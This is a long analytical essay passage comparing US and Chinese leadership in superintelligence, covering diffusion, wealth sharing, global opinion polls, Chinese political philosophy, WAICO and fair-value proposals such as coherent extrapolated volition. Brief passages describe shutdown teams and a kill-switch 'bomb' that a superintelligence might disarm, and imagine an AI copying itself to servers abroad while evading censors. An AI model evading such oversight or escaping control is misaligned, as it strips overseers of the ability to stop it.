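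Ding also compares Anthropic's fears with American officials' mistaken expectation that the internet would bring democracy to China, Russia and Iran. He quotes the internet scholars Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, who think Chinese internet infrastructure is no more likely to make free countries repressive. Anthropic could accept this and still worry about governments that are already repressive and want better tools. The two cases are also less alike than Ding suggests. The internet failed to liberate China because the people in power learned to control it, and AI may well strengthen whoever is in power. The failed prediction is therefore a good reason to distrust technological determinism in general, but only a weak reason to expect that AI won't help autocrats.

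The most serious objection comes from a reader who admires Ding's book on technology and the rise of great powers, but complains that Ding's post hardly considers that AI might improve massively in a short time by improving itself. Ding does mention the possibility, and answers it with an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up their AI agents' poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising the agents. If three people needed such adjustments, Ding says, an entire economy or army will need a long time to adapt.

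That inference is reasonable for AI that still needs human supervisors, but Anthropic is worried about AI that does the supervising and reorganising itself, whereas electricity could not redesign a factory to make use of it. Amodei now says that self-improvement has begun, so the joke that AGI is always two years away is less reassuring than it was in May. Some uses also need hardly any diffusion. A government can exploit a software vulnerability with a small team, even if the rest of its economy has barely adopted AI. Ding's evidence is strongest for factories, offices and supply chains, where waiting for machines, permits and customers still delays the gains from AI. It therefore supports the conclusion that a short lead in models is unlikely to bring quick economic dominance, but it has little bearing on cyberattacks and almost none on a runaway advantage.

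Political systems still matter when AI diffuses slowly. A country then gains influence by using AI widely and well, which the United States does better by Ding's own figures. A commenter on the June 2026 post disagrees, at least about factories. He expects most of the strategic gains to come from industrial automation and thinks China has a fair chance of winning there.

### Who would share the wealth

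Some people who care more about poverty than about free speech see an advantage in a Chinese lead. The participant in the 2025 thread who expects the CCP to spread the wealth from AGI more fairly also thinks fair distribution is at least a hundred times as important as American-style free speech. In the June 2026 post, the author expects an American AGI to entrench an oligarchy, because he or she thinks the best guide to how a country would share future abundance is how it shares what it already has. But the author expects an oligarchy in China as well.

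The usual reply, that Xi opposes "welfarism", rests on an August 2021 speech published in English as *Making Solid Progress Toward Common Prosperity* (2022). In it, he says that the government "cannot take on everything" and that China must avoid the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism" even when it is much richer. The last point matters for AGI because it counters the response that Xi opposes generous welfare only because China can't yet afford it.

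In the same speech, though, Xi promises to raise basic pensions and minimum subsistence payments, improve medical insurance, "adjust excessive incomes" and move towards a property tax. He wants gaps in income and consumption to narrow to an "appropriate range" by the middle of the century. So the commenter who portrayed him as an opponent of subsidised health care and pensions was exaggerating. Xi accepts a basic safety net and higher taxes on the rich, but he wants people to earn their prosperity through hard work. It isn't clear what that would mean once AI did most of the work. A leader might keep the principle and give people pointless jobs, or decide that it no longer applied. More recently, the June 2026 post, citing the New York Times, says the Chinese government has been publicising court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI. This is a small piece of evidence, but it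 fits a policy of preserving jobs better than one of handing out money.

Judging by stated policy, the CCP is more committed to reducing inequality than the present US government, but much less committed to unconditional income support than its admirers hope. American policy could change more in either direction, because voters could demand a basic income and a later government could abolish it.

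This comparison matters little to most of the world. Xi promises prosperity to 1.4 billion Chinese people, and an American basic income would go to Americans. Either would benefit a Peruvian only through cheaper goods, new medicines or foreign aid. Neither Xi's speech nor the American proposals in the thread include a commitment to share the proceeds of AGI with foreigners.

### What people elsewhere think of the two powers

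Recent surveys do not show that people in other countries generally prefer American leadership to China's, which may count against the claim that the United States would clearly be the better leader for everyone. Ray, Vigers and Ritter's *China Edges Past U.S. in Global Approval Ratings* reports Gallup surveys from 2025 in more than 130 countries. Median approval of American leadership fell from 39% to 31% in a year, while median approval of China's rose from 32% to 36%. The Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (2026) covers surveys in 36 countries between February and May 2026. The United States was more popular than China in only six, including India, Japan and South Korea. In Canada, 44% had a favourable view of China and 33% of the United States, compared with 14% and 57% three years earlier.

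The Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), which surveyed people in 25 countries specifically about AI, found a different result.

| Question (median across countries) | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of its leadership, 2025 (Ray and colleagues) | 31% | 36% |
| Approval minus disapproval, 2025 (Ray and colleagues) | −15 | −1 |
| Interferes a great deal or a fair amount in other countries, 17 middle-income countries, 2026 (Pew Research Center) | 75% | 45% |
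| Trust it to regulate AI effectively, 2025 (Pew Research Center) | 37% | 27% |

The figures on interference support the doubters' point about aggression, at least as a description of how people in poorer countries see American power. But opinions of the United States change quickly with its presidents. Gallup's approval figure reached 49% in 2009, under Barack Obama, and dropped to 30% in Trump's first term, while China's has mostly stayed in the low thirties. A rating that depends so much on who is president is weak evidence about which country would be the better steward of AGI over decades. People still tend to think the US government respects its citizens' freedoms more than China's does, although in Sweden, for example, the share who think the US government respects those freedoms fell from 61% in 2021 to 27% in 2026.

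The polls are better evidence that neither country could claim the world's consent. In 45% of the countries that Gallup surveyed, more people disapproved than approved of both powers. Most countries had a weak preference between them or none. When Pew asked people whom they trusted to regulate AI, the European Union came first with 53%, although its companies are well behind the frontier.

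## The case for central direction and for Chinese political traditions

People who see merits in China's system of government, or in the traditions that its defenders appeal to, don't all see the same ones. Several philosophers think that ability and virtue are better grounds for holding power than winning an election. Chinese officials present their country as the champion of poorer states that want AI without American supervision. A few outside observers, who have little affection for the CCP, suspect that a party so anxious about its power would switch off a dangerous AI sooner than the US government would.

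### Rulers chosen by merit

Daniel A. Bell, a Canadian political theorist who has spent much of his career in China, defends what he calls political meritocracy. As China Books Review's *Meritocracy with Chinese characteristics* explains, he wants a country to select its leaders for their ability and virtue rather than by ballot. Democracies already select some experts in narrow fields on merit, and in *The China Model* (2015) Bell extends the principle to the people who run the country. He would keep elections in villages, let officials experiment with policies at the middle levels of government, and reserve the top for people who had proved themselves over decades.

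Bell once favoured a parliament with one elected house and one house of "meritocrats". Bai (2016), in a review of *The China Model*, writes that Bell gave up the idea because voting makes people feel powerful, so the elected house would soon overshadow the other. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan share much of China's Confucian heritage, and all three adopted ordinary electoral democracy.

The reviewer, Tongdong Bai, is a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai who still favours the mixed parliament. In *Against Political Equality* (2020) he criticises one person, one vote on Confucian grounds. Confucians judge a government by how well it serves the people, and Bai accepts that the people know best whether they are content, so he keeps an elected house. But he argues that many voters understand little about the policies they vote on and have little reason to consider foreigners or future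 generations, who have no vote.

Bai is writing about legislatures, not AI, but identifies a gap in the case for democracies, since the woman in Lagos is one of those foreigners. A house of meritocrats might consider her interests, but only if its members cared about her, and she couldn't vote for them either.

Bell argues that political authorities should control AI research so that it serves morally good ends. He and Wang Pei discuss this in their 2020 book *Just Hierarchy*, and he summarises the argument in *Daniel A Bell replies*, a letter to a book-review site. Ideally, he thinks, people from different cultures would agree on the goals and limits of the research and enforce them worldwide. Since that may be unrealistic, he suggests that the CCP might lead the struggle against malevolent AI as a second best, on two conditions. The party must be committed to Marx's ideal of a society in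 which machines do most of the necessary work and people are free to be creative, and it should also hold Confucian values that put harmonious relationships first.

Bell was replying to a reviewer who had objected to the book's conclusion, which urges readers to "pray for the victory of the CCP". The conditions make that conclusion much less alarming, but the whole argument depends on them, and it is doubtful that the party meets them. Xi's warning that welfare breeds idleness fits badly with a future in which machines have freed people from work.

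Writing in 2020, Bell also cites the pandemic. Although he admits that Chinese officials made terrible mistakes at the start, he thinks their success in containing the virus supports his view that dangerous technology may require a strong government. But in the 2025 podcast interview *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, Patel asked Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California San Diego, why nobody had ended the zero-COVID policy sooner. Shih answered that good advice reaches the top, but that party leaders will accept deaths and slower growth to avoid losing any power, for example to more independent scientists. Such a government can stop something very quickly, but it may also keep a bad policy for years.

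### A world with no outsiders

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants to reform relations between countries. His central concept is *tianxia*, or "all under heaven". Zarrow (2025), in a review of Zhao's *All under Heaven*, traces the term to ancient bronzes and early classics, and notes that translators also render it as "empire", meaning China. Critics can therefore suspect that Zhao is describing a Chinese empire, but he says he means a shared system that includes every nation. He isn't sure that China is a model of tianxia, though he thinks it can be seen as a smaller example because it has had a tradition of "one country, many systems" since the Han dynasty.

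Zhao explained the details to the sociologist Hanafi (2024) in *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy*. A tianxia system includes every country, so none can push the harm from its actions onto outsiders. Its members try to minimise hostility before they maximise their own interests. They also follow a principle that Zhao calls Confucian improvement, which requires a change to benefit everyone. Economists' standard of Pareto improvement requires only that somebody gains and nobody loses.

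If an American AGI doubled incomes in the United States and left Nigeria as it was, this would be a Pareto improvement but not a Confucian one, which requires everyone to gain. The Confucian principle is still fairly weak, because the same AGI would satisfy it if each Nigerian received one extra dollar a year. Zhao's revision of the Golden Rule is stricter. Under it, we should avoid doing to others what *they* wouldn't like, rather than what *we* wouldn't like others to do to us. Foreigners would then decide for themselves what counts as harming them, which neither Washington nor Beijing lets them do at present.

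Zhao has also written about superintelligence, in an essay that Jeffrey Ding translated. Ding reports in *The Bostrom of China?* that Zhao considers superintelligence a threat to human existence and proposes some minimum conditions for safety. People would need practically unlimited energy, perhaps from very efficient solar power, so that they don't have to compete with AI for it. Engineers would have to build in a kind of bomb that destroys any system that tries to modify its own programming. Zhao adds that technical measures aren't enough and that the world also needs a tianxia system. A superintelligence might, however, find a way to disarm the bomb.

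Zhao would keep elections within a country, but he wants a "smart democracy" in which each person casts one vote for a candidate and one against. The candidate with the highest net score wins, so 41% for and 11% against (30 points) beats 51% for and 31% against (20 points). By this rule China would have beaten the United States in Gallup's global survey, with a net score of −1 against −15. Voters would decide what is desirable, and a scientific committee would then approve or reject their choices based on what is feasible. Zhao thinks a "super AI" may eventually help with these decisions.

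### Who judges merit, and who removes a bad ruler?

Hanafi asked who would nominate the experts on the committee. Zhao conceded that there is no perfect solution and suggested relying on reputation, such as major scientific prizes. That might work for choosing people to judge whether a reactor is safe, but it would work much less well for judging whether a country should build a superintelligence, because prizewinners in the field disagree about that and some own shares in AI companies.

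Bell's argument has the same problem on a larger scale. In China, the party's leaders decide who has merit, and Shih, who has collected biographical data on the Chinese elite, is sceptical about how they do it. He thinks officials can't rise without political skill, whatever their expertise. He cites He Lifeng, a vice-premier who promoted a Manhattan-sized district of empty office buildings in Tianjin. Shih suspects that Xi trusts some officials because they aren't very good and so depend on him. But he puts Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier he expects to handle AGI, in the top quarter of the Politburo for that job, even though Ding was educated in metal forging. Even so, Xi is the main judge of officials' merit, and his own position depends on whom he promotes.

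Liberal critics made similar complaints when Bell's book appeared. ChinaFile's *The Problem With the China Model* denies that Bell describes the real China. Another review on the same site, *A New Book Praises China's Governance Model, But Overlooks Its Politics*, begins with the 2015 explosions at a chemical warehouse in Tianjin, which killed 173 people, and blames them on the ties between money and political power that weaken Chinese regulators. Bell himself lists failings of the Chinese system, but Mirsky replies in a review of *The China Model* that a Chinese author who published the same list in China would go to prison.

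Bell can fairly answer that he is defending an ideal, and that bad practice doesn't refute an ideal any more than Trump refutes democracy. But then he can't cite China's successes as evidence for the ideal while excusing its failures. And China's actual government, not the ideal one, would control a Chinese superintelligence.

There is also no regular way to remove a bad ruler. When Bell published his book, a Chinese president could serve only two terms, but the legislature abolished that limit in 2018. Shih says Xi's colleagues used to debate the party leader and sometimes overruled him. Xi has since moved most decisions into small groups that he chairs, where nearly everyone else ranks below him and nobody dares to disagree.

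Powerful AI would make both problems worse. If a superintelligence can draft the budget and plan the vaccination campaign, a ruler's own ability hardly matters, and nearly everything depends on her virtue. Examinations measure ability fairly well, but nobody has a reliable test of virtue, and someone who wants power badly enough can behave well for thirty years to get it. Shih describes how Xi took unglamorous provincial posts and avoided confrontation while cultivating army officers, then purged his rivals one after another once he was in charge. Elected leaders can fake virtue too, but voters may later be able to vote them out.

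### Harmony and the duties of roles

Other Chinese philosophers ask how people should live with AI, whoever governs them. *Context and Inquiry*, the introduction to a collection of essays on AI by Chinese philosophers, explains that for Confucians, a person's relationships make her who she is. Her roles as a daughter, a teacher or a friend come with duties.

This has specific consequences for the design of AI. Bell (2026), in *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, suggests that engineers might make care robots ugly, so that old people don't become attached to a machine instead of their families. Confucians would welcome a self-driving car because the family can talk on the way. They would accept an AI teacher only where no human one is available, since a good teacher also sets an example and goes out to eat and sing with the students after class.

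The same traditions give much less definite guidance on superintelligence. Song reports in *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence* that many Chinese philosophers doubt that machines will surpass people. She thinks the prospect causes less panic in China because Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism don't put humans at the top of the universe. Daoist stories are full of immortals, and an AI could be one more superior being. Some scholars would treat AI systems as friends, but Bell and Wang strongly disagree. In a 2020 interview with the Center on National Security, Bell said that machines exist to serve people and that he worried about advanced AI making us its slaves. The philosopher Stephen Angle, in *Angle Reviews Bell and Wang, Just Hierarchy*, finds some of Bell and Wang's thinking too modern and would start from care and reciprocity instead.

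Song says people can't make moral AI until they become more reflective and give up zero-sum competition. Neither a Chinese nor an American government that took this seriously would race, so it isn't a reason for China to lead.

It is also unclear how far the CCP can claim this inheritance. Zhang (2018), in *The Future of Meritocracy*, says that Bell should pay more attention to the tension between the Confucian and revolutionary traditions. In the 1970s the party ran a national campaign against Confucius, but the old ideas are more useful to it today. A tradition once used to urge rulers to restrain themselves can also be used to encourage citizens to trust their rulers. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (2026) argues that the tradition of the sage-king, a ruler whose wisdom entitles him to obedience, helps to legitimise strong state leadership in AI.

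### What the Chinese government says it wants

In November 2026, China became the first country to ratify the agreement founding the Shanghai-based World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* quotes Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun promising a fair system of global AI governance and inviting more countries to join. Twenty-nine states, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Ethiopia, signed the agreement in July, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) puts the number of founding members at 38.

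Xi set out the reasoning behind it on 17 July, when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xi (2026), in *Full text*, the official English version of the speech, makes four recommendations:

- *Development.* Countries should share technology, including open-source models, and use AI to modernise their industries.
- *Security.* AI must always remain under human control, and governments need laws, monitoring and emergency plans. No country should stretch the concept of national security or put its own security above that of others.
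- *Culture.* AI should not erode the diversity of civilisations, and developers should shape its values with "humanity's common values".
- *Governance.* States should agree on common rules, recognise the important role of the United Nations, and help poorer countries to catch up.

The speech builds on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2023 and which is more explicit about sovereignty. It says every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or social system, and it opposes using AI to interfere in another country's internal affairs. The phrase "social system" is important because it gives a one-party state the same standing as a democracy.

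For many governments this is an attractive offer. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the launch, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" can't govern AI. Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. The training places are less generous than they sound, because dividing them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, would give each country seven or eight a year.

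Practice departs from the principles in several places. Xi praises the United Nations, but China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a push to shape AI governance outside the UN system. The Business Times' *Waico* points out that no member of the G7 or the European Union has joined, and interprets Xi's remark about national security as a rebuke to the United States. But China itself cited national security when it restricted exports of seven rare earth metals in April 2025. Russia, one of WAICO's founders, is occupying part of a neighbouring country, which is hard to reconcile with respect for sovereignty.

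The most revealing gap in China's stated principles is that they protect a country's culture from other countries but don't protect minority cultures from their own government. Xi wants to protect the "uniqueness of cultures of different countries", which entitles the Chinese state to protection against American AI but gives a Uyghur no similar protection against the Chinese state. Governments can have equal rights while the people they govern have very unequal ones. This matters to someone in a third country who wonders which country should lead. China's principles would let her government run its own AI policy, which is valuable to her only if that government is decent.

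WAICO also leaves open who would control a superintelligence. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an account of the agreement on the Russian business site Клерк.ру, lists WAICO's tasks as exchanging experience and technology, aligning national strategies, and running joint projects in research and education. These tasks are useful, but none would give Ethiopia a vote on what a Chinese laboratory builds.

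### A party that might pull the plug

The argument from restraint starts from the party's fear of losing power. In the interview with Patel, Shih cites a speech at Davos in which Ding Xuexiang said that China should invest in AI but couldn't go all out without knowing where the brakes were. Shih thinks party leaders fear that a foreign enemy or a rival inside the party could use AI to take power from them, or that an AGI could take off and undermine their authority. He expects them to put people in government agencies and companies whose job is to stop the AI if necessary. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek can already shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has such a team.

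The June 2026 LessWrong post argues that this interview reverses the usual view. If the danger is a rogue superintelligence that obeys nobody, then the more obsessed with power you think the party is, the more you can trust it to stop one. The post also expresses the fear that American officials would hesitate to interfere with private companies until a scandal forced them to act.

The author offers some evidence that China is willing to slow down. After the US government lifted its ban on selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Beijing refused them. A country that was behind and wanted to win above all else would presumably take every chip it could get. But Beijing seems to have refused the chips to help its own chip industry, as the author acknowledges, so the refusal is evidence of patience more than of caution. Chinese companies have also kept using American chips in data centres abroad,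 as their difficulties with the November rule show.

The court rulings that protect workers from replacement by AI will lead companies to buy less of it, because a company that can't dismiss the people whose work an AI now does has to pay for both. The author thinks China can't easily afford this, because private investment in Chinese AI came to only $12.4 billion in 2025, against $285.9 billion in the United States. Even with the author's highest figure for Chinese government funding, $56 billion, the Chinese total is less than a quarter of American private investment. However, the rulings slow the use of AI rather than frontier research, and they haven't stopped the government from promoting its use. Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan with training and technology support* cites an AI adoption rate of more than 80% in major Chinese industries.

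China also regulates AI companions, chatbots that imitate a human personality, more strictly than Western countries do. A draft from December 2025 required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours and to have a human take over when someone talked about suicide. Rules on such services took effect on 15 July 2026. That month, the South China Morning Post reported in *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* that two of the largest companies were withdrawing products. This is the best evidence that Beijing will make its own companies give up an AI product for safety, though it isn't evidence that Beijing would give up a strategic weapon.

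Some people give little weight to Chinese restraint. In a thread that DMMF started on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant suggested that China might be a better steward of AI than the United States, since its leaders seem to take global catastrophes seriously. Someone who had spent almost a decade in China replied that restraint is easy while a country is far behind, and that Chinese officials would talk very differently if they were close to AGI. Shih's own account partly supports this. When DeepSeek became famous, officials were enthusiastic, Xi met its founder, and companies adopted its models as fast as they could. Shih says Xi personally wants to win the technological competition with the United States.

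Even leaders who sincerely want to stop a rogue AI can't act if nobody tells them about it. The June 2026 post cites Chernobyl and predicts that an official who noticed a problem would ignore it or patch it over, because nobody wants to be the troublemaker. During the Great Leap Forward, local officials reported harvests that didn't exist. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues about a new virus. An engineer at a Chinese laboratory would remember Li's case, and might not risk even a private warning to the party unless she was sure that her superiors wanted to hear it.

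It also matters what the people who can shut down an AI are watching for. When Patel asked what would make them do so, Shih's example was an AI that produced material about Falun Gong, a banned religious movement, faster than the censors could remove it. A team watching for forbidden content could easily miss an AI that praised Xi while copying itself to servers abroad, and a superintelligence with its own goals would have good reason to avoid offending the censors.

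The fear of losing power can also push the party in the opposite direction. An uncontrolled AI would threaten Xi, but one that obeyed him would be his best protection against rivals, protesters and disloyal generals. A commenter under the June 2026 post was surprised that the author had hardly considered this, and the author admitted to being vague about it. If party leaders believed that their engineers had solved alignment, the fear that was supposed to make them stop would lead them to speed up instead. They would then be relying on the word of engineers who, in that political system, have good reason to reassure them.

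As a citizen of an American ally, the author would probably still prefer an American lead if the AI could be controlled, but no longer thinks a Chinese lead would be much worse. The author also wishes people would stop using the race to justify anything.

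## The case that no single state's values should decide

An outsider who distrusts both Washington and Beijing might want neither of them to choose the values of a superintelligence. People who take this view want a procedure that everyone could accept as fair to decide whose values count, whichever country builds superintelligence first. Many of them agree that political systems differ morally and that the first controller's values might last for centuries, and for those reasons they don't want to leave the choice to one government.

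### Principles for people who disagree

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides alignment into the technical question of how to give an AI system values and the normative question of which values to give it. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, doesn't think we should find the true moral theory and program it into machines. He doubts that any theory we have now is the whole truth. Even if one were, its supporters couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument, because reasonable people disagree about how to live. An AI system that enforced the theory would impose it on billions of people who reject it, which he fears would lead to domination.

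He asks instead which principles for AI people could accept while still disagreeing about morality. Much of his answer comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls.

One route is to look for what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are Gabriel's main example. Some people support them because they consider human life sacred, others because they see them as a contract between citizens and the state, and others because they promote welfare. There are African, Islamic, Western and Confucian arguments for them. Gabriel objects to the simpler option of aligning each country's AI with that country's own idea of justice, on the grounds that some widely supported practices are oppressive and that ruling a territory doesn't entitle a government to use AI however it likes. This puts him at odds with the Chinese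 government, which says every state has an equal right to AI, whatever its social system.

The principles that people agree on most give an AI system the least guidance. Nearly everyone accepts a right not to suffer violence, but that right only rules out some actions. Rights to health care or education would give the system goals, but they have much less support. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 codes of AI ethics, which found agreement on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but the codes differed on what those principles meant. Some people think fairness requires only unbiased procedures, while others think it also requires that the poor get a share of the gains. Companies and other private organisations wrote the largest share of the codes, and Africa, Central Asia, and South and Central America had little part in them.

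A second route is Rawls's veil of ignorance. Suppose you had to choose rules for AI without knowing whether you would be an engineer in California, a party official in Beijing or the woman in Lagos, or even what moral beliefs you would hold. Gabriel expects that you would want AI to be safe, and probably under human control. You might also insist that it bring the greatest benefit to the worst-off. If that principle applied to the whole world, AI wouldn't be aligned until it helped the poorest people on earth, so neither an American basic income nor Xi's common prosperity would be enough.

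Not everyone agrees about what people would choose behind the veil. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would maximise average welfare. Suppose one policy gives everybody 10 units of welfare, and another gives 90% of people 20 units and the other 10% only 5. The second policy averages 18.5 units, so Harsanyi's chooser would take it, but someone who prioritises the worst-off would choose the first. The veil prevents people from favouring themselves, but they can still disagree about how much risk to accept.

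The remaining route is to combine people's actual views, by adding up their preferences or by holding votes. Voting has the advantage that people really do agree to the result, whereas nobody has ever stood behind the veil. But suppose that three equally large groups rank three principles for AI as follows:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Liberty | Welfare | Harmony |
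| Group 2 | Welfare | Harmony | Liberty |
| Group 3 | Harmony | Liberty | Welfare |

Of three groups, two prefer liberty to welfare, two prefer welfare to harmony, and two prefer harmony to liberty, so whichever principle is chosen, two of the three groups prefer another. Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is general. With three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking can always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options only by how people rank those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Gabriel concludes that no perfect system exists, but hopes that public discussion can still identify principles that people will support. He doesn't settle whether individuals or states should vote.

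*A Matter of Principle?* (2025), a later paper by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling, argues that AI developers' current aims, such as following human intentions or being "helpful, honest and harmless", give too little guidance when a system serves many parties. It also argues that the usual justification for these aims is of the wrong kind. Gabriel and Keeling want systems to follow principles that result from fair processes and could be justified to the public.

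In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three current alignment methods: crowdsourcing moral judgments, training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and training it on a written constitution. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives good reason to think a model's answer is correct, or makes it politically legitimate to act on that answer.

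### What humanity would want if it knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out for itself what humanity would want. He gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, and in that sense he wants box B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition, as opposed to his decision to ask for box A.

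The AI would do the same for everyone alive, on much harder questions. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further in one another's company. It would then act on the wishes that agree. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong and settled wish of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one of 60%. In Yudkowsky's first version, the AI would need much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to keep them away from one. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would shut down safely.

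Yudkowsky proposes that an AI act on what people would want on reflection, rather than on a fixed list of principles, because whoever writes the list might be wrong. An American of 1800 would have been appalled by much of the America of 2000, including things we now consider moral progress, and our descendants will probably think something we do every day is a crime. Under his proposal, people could also get rid of the procedure itself if they would want that on reflection.

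Yudkowsky also had a political aim, which was to give people no reason to fight over who builds the system. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who can build a superintelligence but are afraid of ruining the future by giving it the wrong values. They ask what advice they would give an atheistic American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless, because he wouldn't. They need advice general enough that each side might accept it from the other. Yudkowsky thinks they would tell him not to trust his present beliefs, and to include the whole world because they couldn't persuade him to include only Muslims. If both projects followed that advice, they would build much the same system.

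If the US and Chinese governments both did this, the difference between an American and a Chinese future (*d* in the formula for the moral stake) would fall to about zero. Each would still have reason to worry about the other's engineering, but not about its ideology.

Yudkowsky limits the argument to projects that are afraid of their own mistakes and don't simply want to rule the world. Even then, he admits he doesn't know whether two such projects would still have anything to fight over. Neither the American nor the Chinese government clearly qualifies. Each would also need to know that the other was sincere, and an American inspector would find it very hard to tell whether a Chinese system was extrapolating the wishes of humanity or of the Politburo.

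The programmers would also keep a good deal of influence. Different definitions of volition might lead to different futures, and as Yudkowsky says, "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He considers appointing a "Last Judge" who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome, which would give one person a veto over humanity's future. And if thoughtful people from different cultures would still disagree however much they learned, the procedure would produce few recommendations. Nobody knows how to build such a system. Yudkowsky thought that choosing a good aim was easier than designing a framework for an AI's aims that wouldn't wipe out humanity.

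### Eighty per cent of a very large pie

Governments could agree to share power without solving any of these problems. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, describes a possible bargain in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). China would let the United States develop superintelligence alone. In return, the United States would promise to respect Chinese sovereignty and to share power and benefits afterwards. He thinks this would be in America's own interest, because 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing.

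On average the two options give America the same amount of pie, so the first is better only if extra pie is worth less the more you already have, which is true of most things people buy. The size of the pie determines how much a country should be willing to give up for certainty.

Suppose that a country's income today is 1, that superintelligence creates a windfall of *W*, and that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, so that each doubling of income is worth the same. If the country's chance of winning a race for the whole windfall is *p*, and a loser keeps its present income, then it should prefer a guaranteed share *s* whenever

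log(1 + *sW*) > *p* log(1 + *W*).

The table gives the smallest share worth accepting for two invented windfalls.

| Chance of winning the race | Windfall of 3 times today's income | Windfall of 1,000 times today's income |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 3% |
| 80% | 68% | 25% |
| 90% | 83% | 50% |
| 95% | 91% | 71% |

With the larger windfall, the American and Chinese governments could still reach a deal if both were somewhat overconfident. If each were 80% sure of winning, at least one would be mistaken, but each should be willing to accept 25% of the windfall, which would leave half of it to divide. They couldn't agree over the smaller windfall, because each would demand 68%. If both were about 90% sure, they couldn't agree over the larger one either.

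This argument is strong for income but weaker for power and ideology. Someone who wants as many planets as possible to live under her principles may think twice as many planets is twice as good. For her, a guaranteed 80% share is worth no more than the gamble. A leader who wants supremacy may not want to share at all, because anything his rival gets makes his own share less valuable.

The bargain also depends on a promise that America could break. Like Acemoglu and Robinson's rich elite, America would be tempted to break it once nobody could threaten it. MacAskill says that the commitment must be credible, and suggests tracking computing power and AI researchers to verify that both sides comply. That could show that China wasn't secretly building its own system, but not that America would still keep its word ten years later.

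### Several governments on one board

A promise is easier to believe if its recipients have seats on the board, so MacAskill also considers a multilateral project in which several governments develop AGI together. He thinks including China looks extremely infeasible at present, but points out that Egypt and Israel became strategic partners after several wars.

MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed only interim agreements at first, which made other countries more willing to join the United States. Negotiations on permanent agreements began five years later, and those came into force four years after that. MacAskill wants major new laws and institutions to expire, perhaps after 20 years or after AI systems have done a certain amount of computation, unless governments renew them. Thomas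 Jefferson similarly thought that every constitution should lapse after 19 years.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives a more detailed design, though it calls its conclusions weakly held. It favours a project led by a coalition of democratic governments instead of by companies or all countries. Each member would have a fixed number of votes. One vote per person would let a country take control by creating millions of digital citizens, and one vote per country would give about a hundred small states each at least 100 times as much power per person as the United States. Countries outside the coalition would receive large benefits and assurances that it would respect their sovereignty, but authoritarian governments would get little formal power.

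This is closer to Amodei's coalition of democracies than to a worldwide vote, partly because the US government would never accept a global democracy. Another reason is that in a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

Forethought also argues that a coalition captures most of the gain in moral diversity. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. Counting this way makes sense if the aim is to hear many different moral views, since the billionth person adds few new ones. But if people have a right to a say in what governs them, it is a bad way to count, because a woman in Lagos who is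 outside the coalition has no more say under it than under a dictator.

Forethought raises a more basic worry that any such project might turn into a world government without anyone planning it. If alignment works, somebody must decide what the AI obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If AI then improves itself very quickly, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and the board would decide what happened to the rest of the world. Having many members makes this more likely, because together they would have more military power, might control the whole chip supply chain, and would face fewer strong opponents.

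If one member of a multilateral project became authoritarian, the others could resist. But suppose, using invented figures, that a project run by one state has a 40% chance of becoming a world government, and that half of such governments would turn into autocracies. The overall risk of autocracy is then 20%. If a multilateral project has a 60% chance of becoming a world government, it is safer only if fewer than a third of those governments would turn into autocracies. Sharing control would have to make a world government much less likely to turn into an autocracy, to offset the greater chance of one forming.

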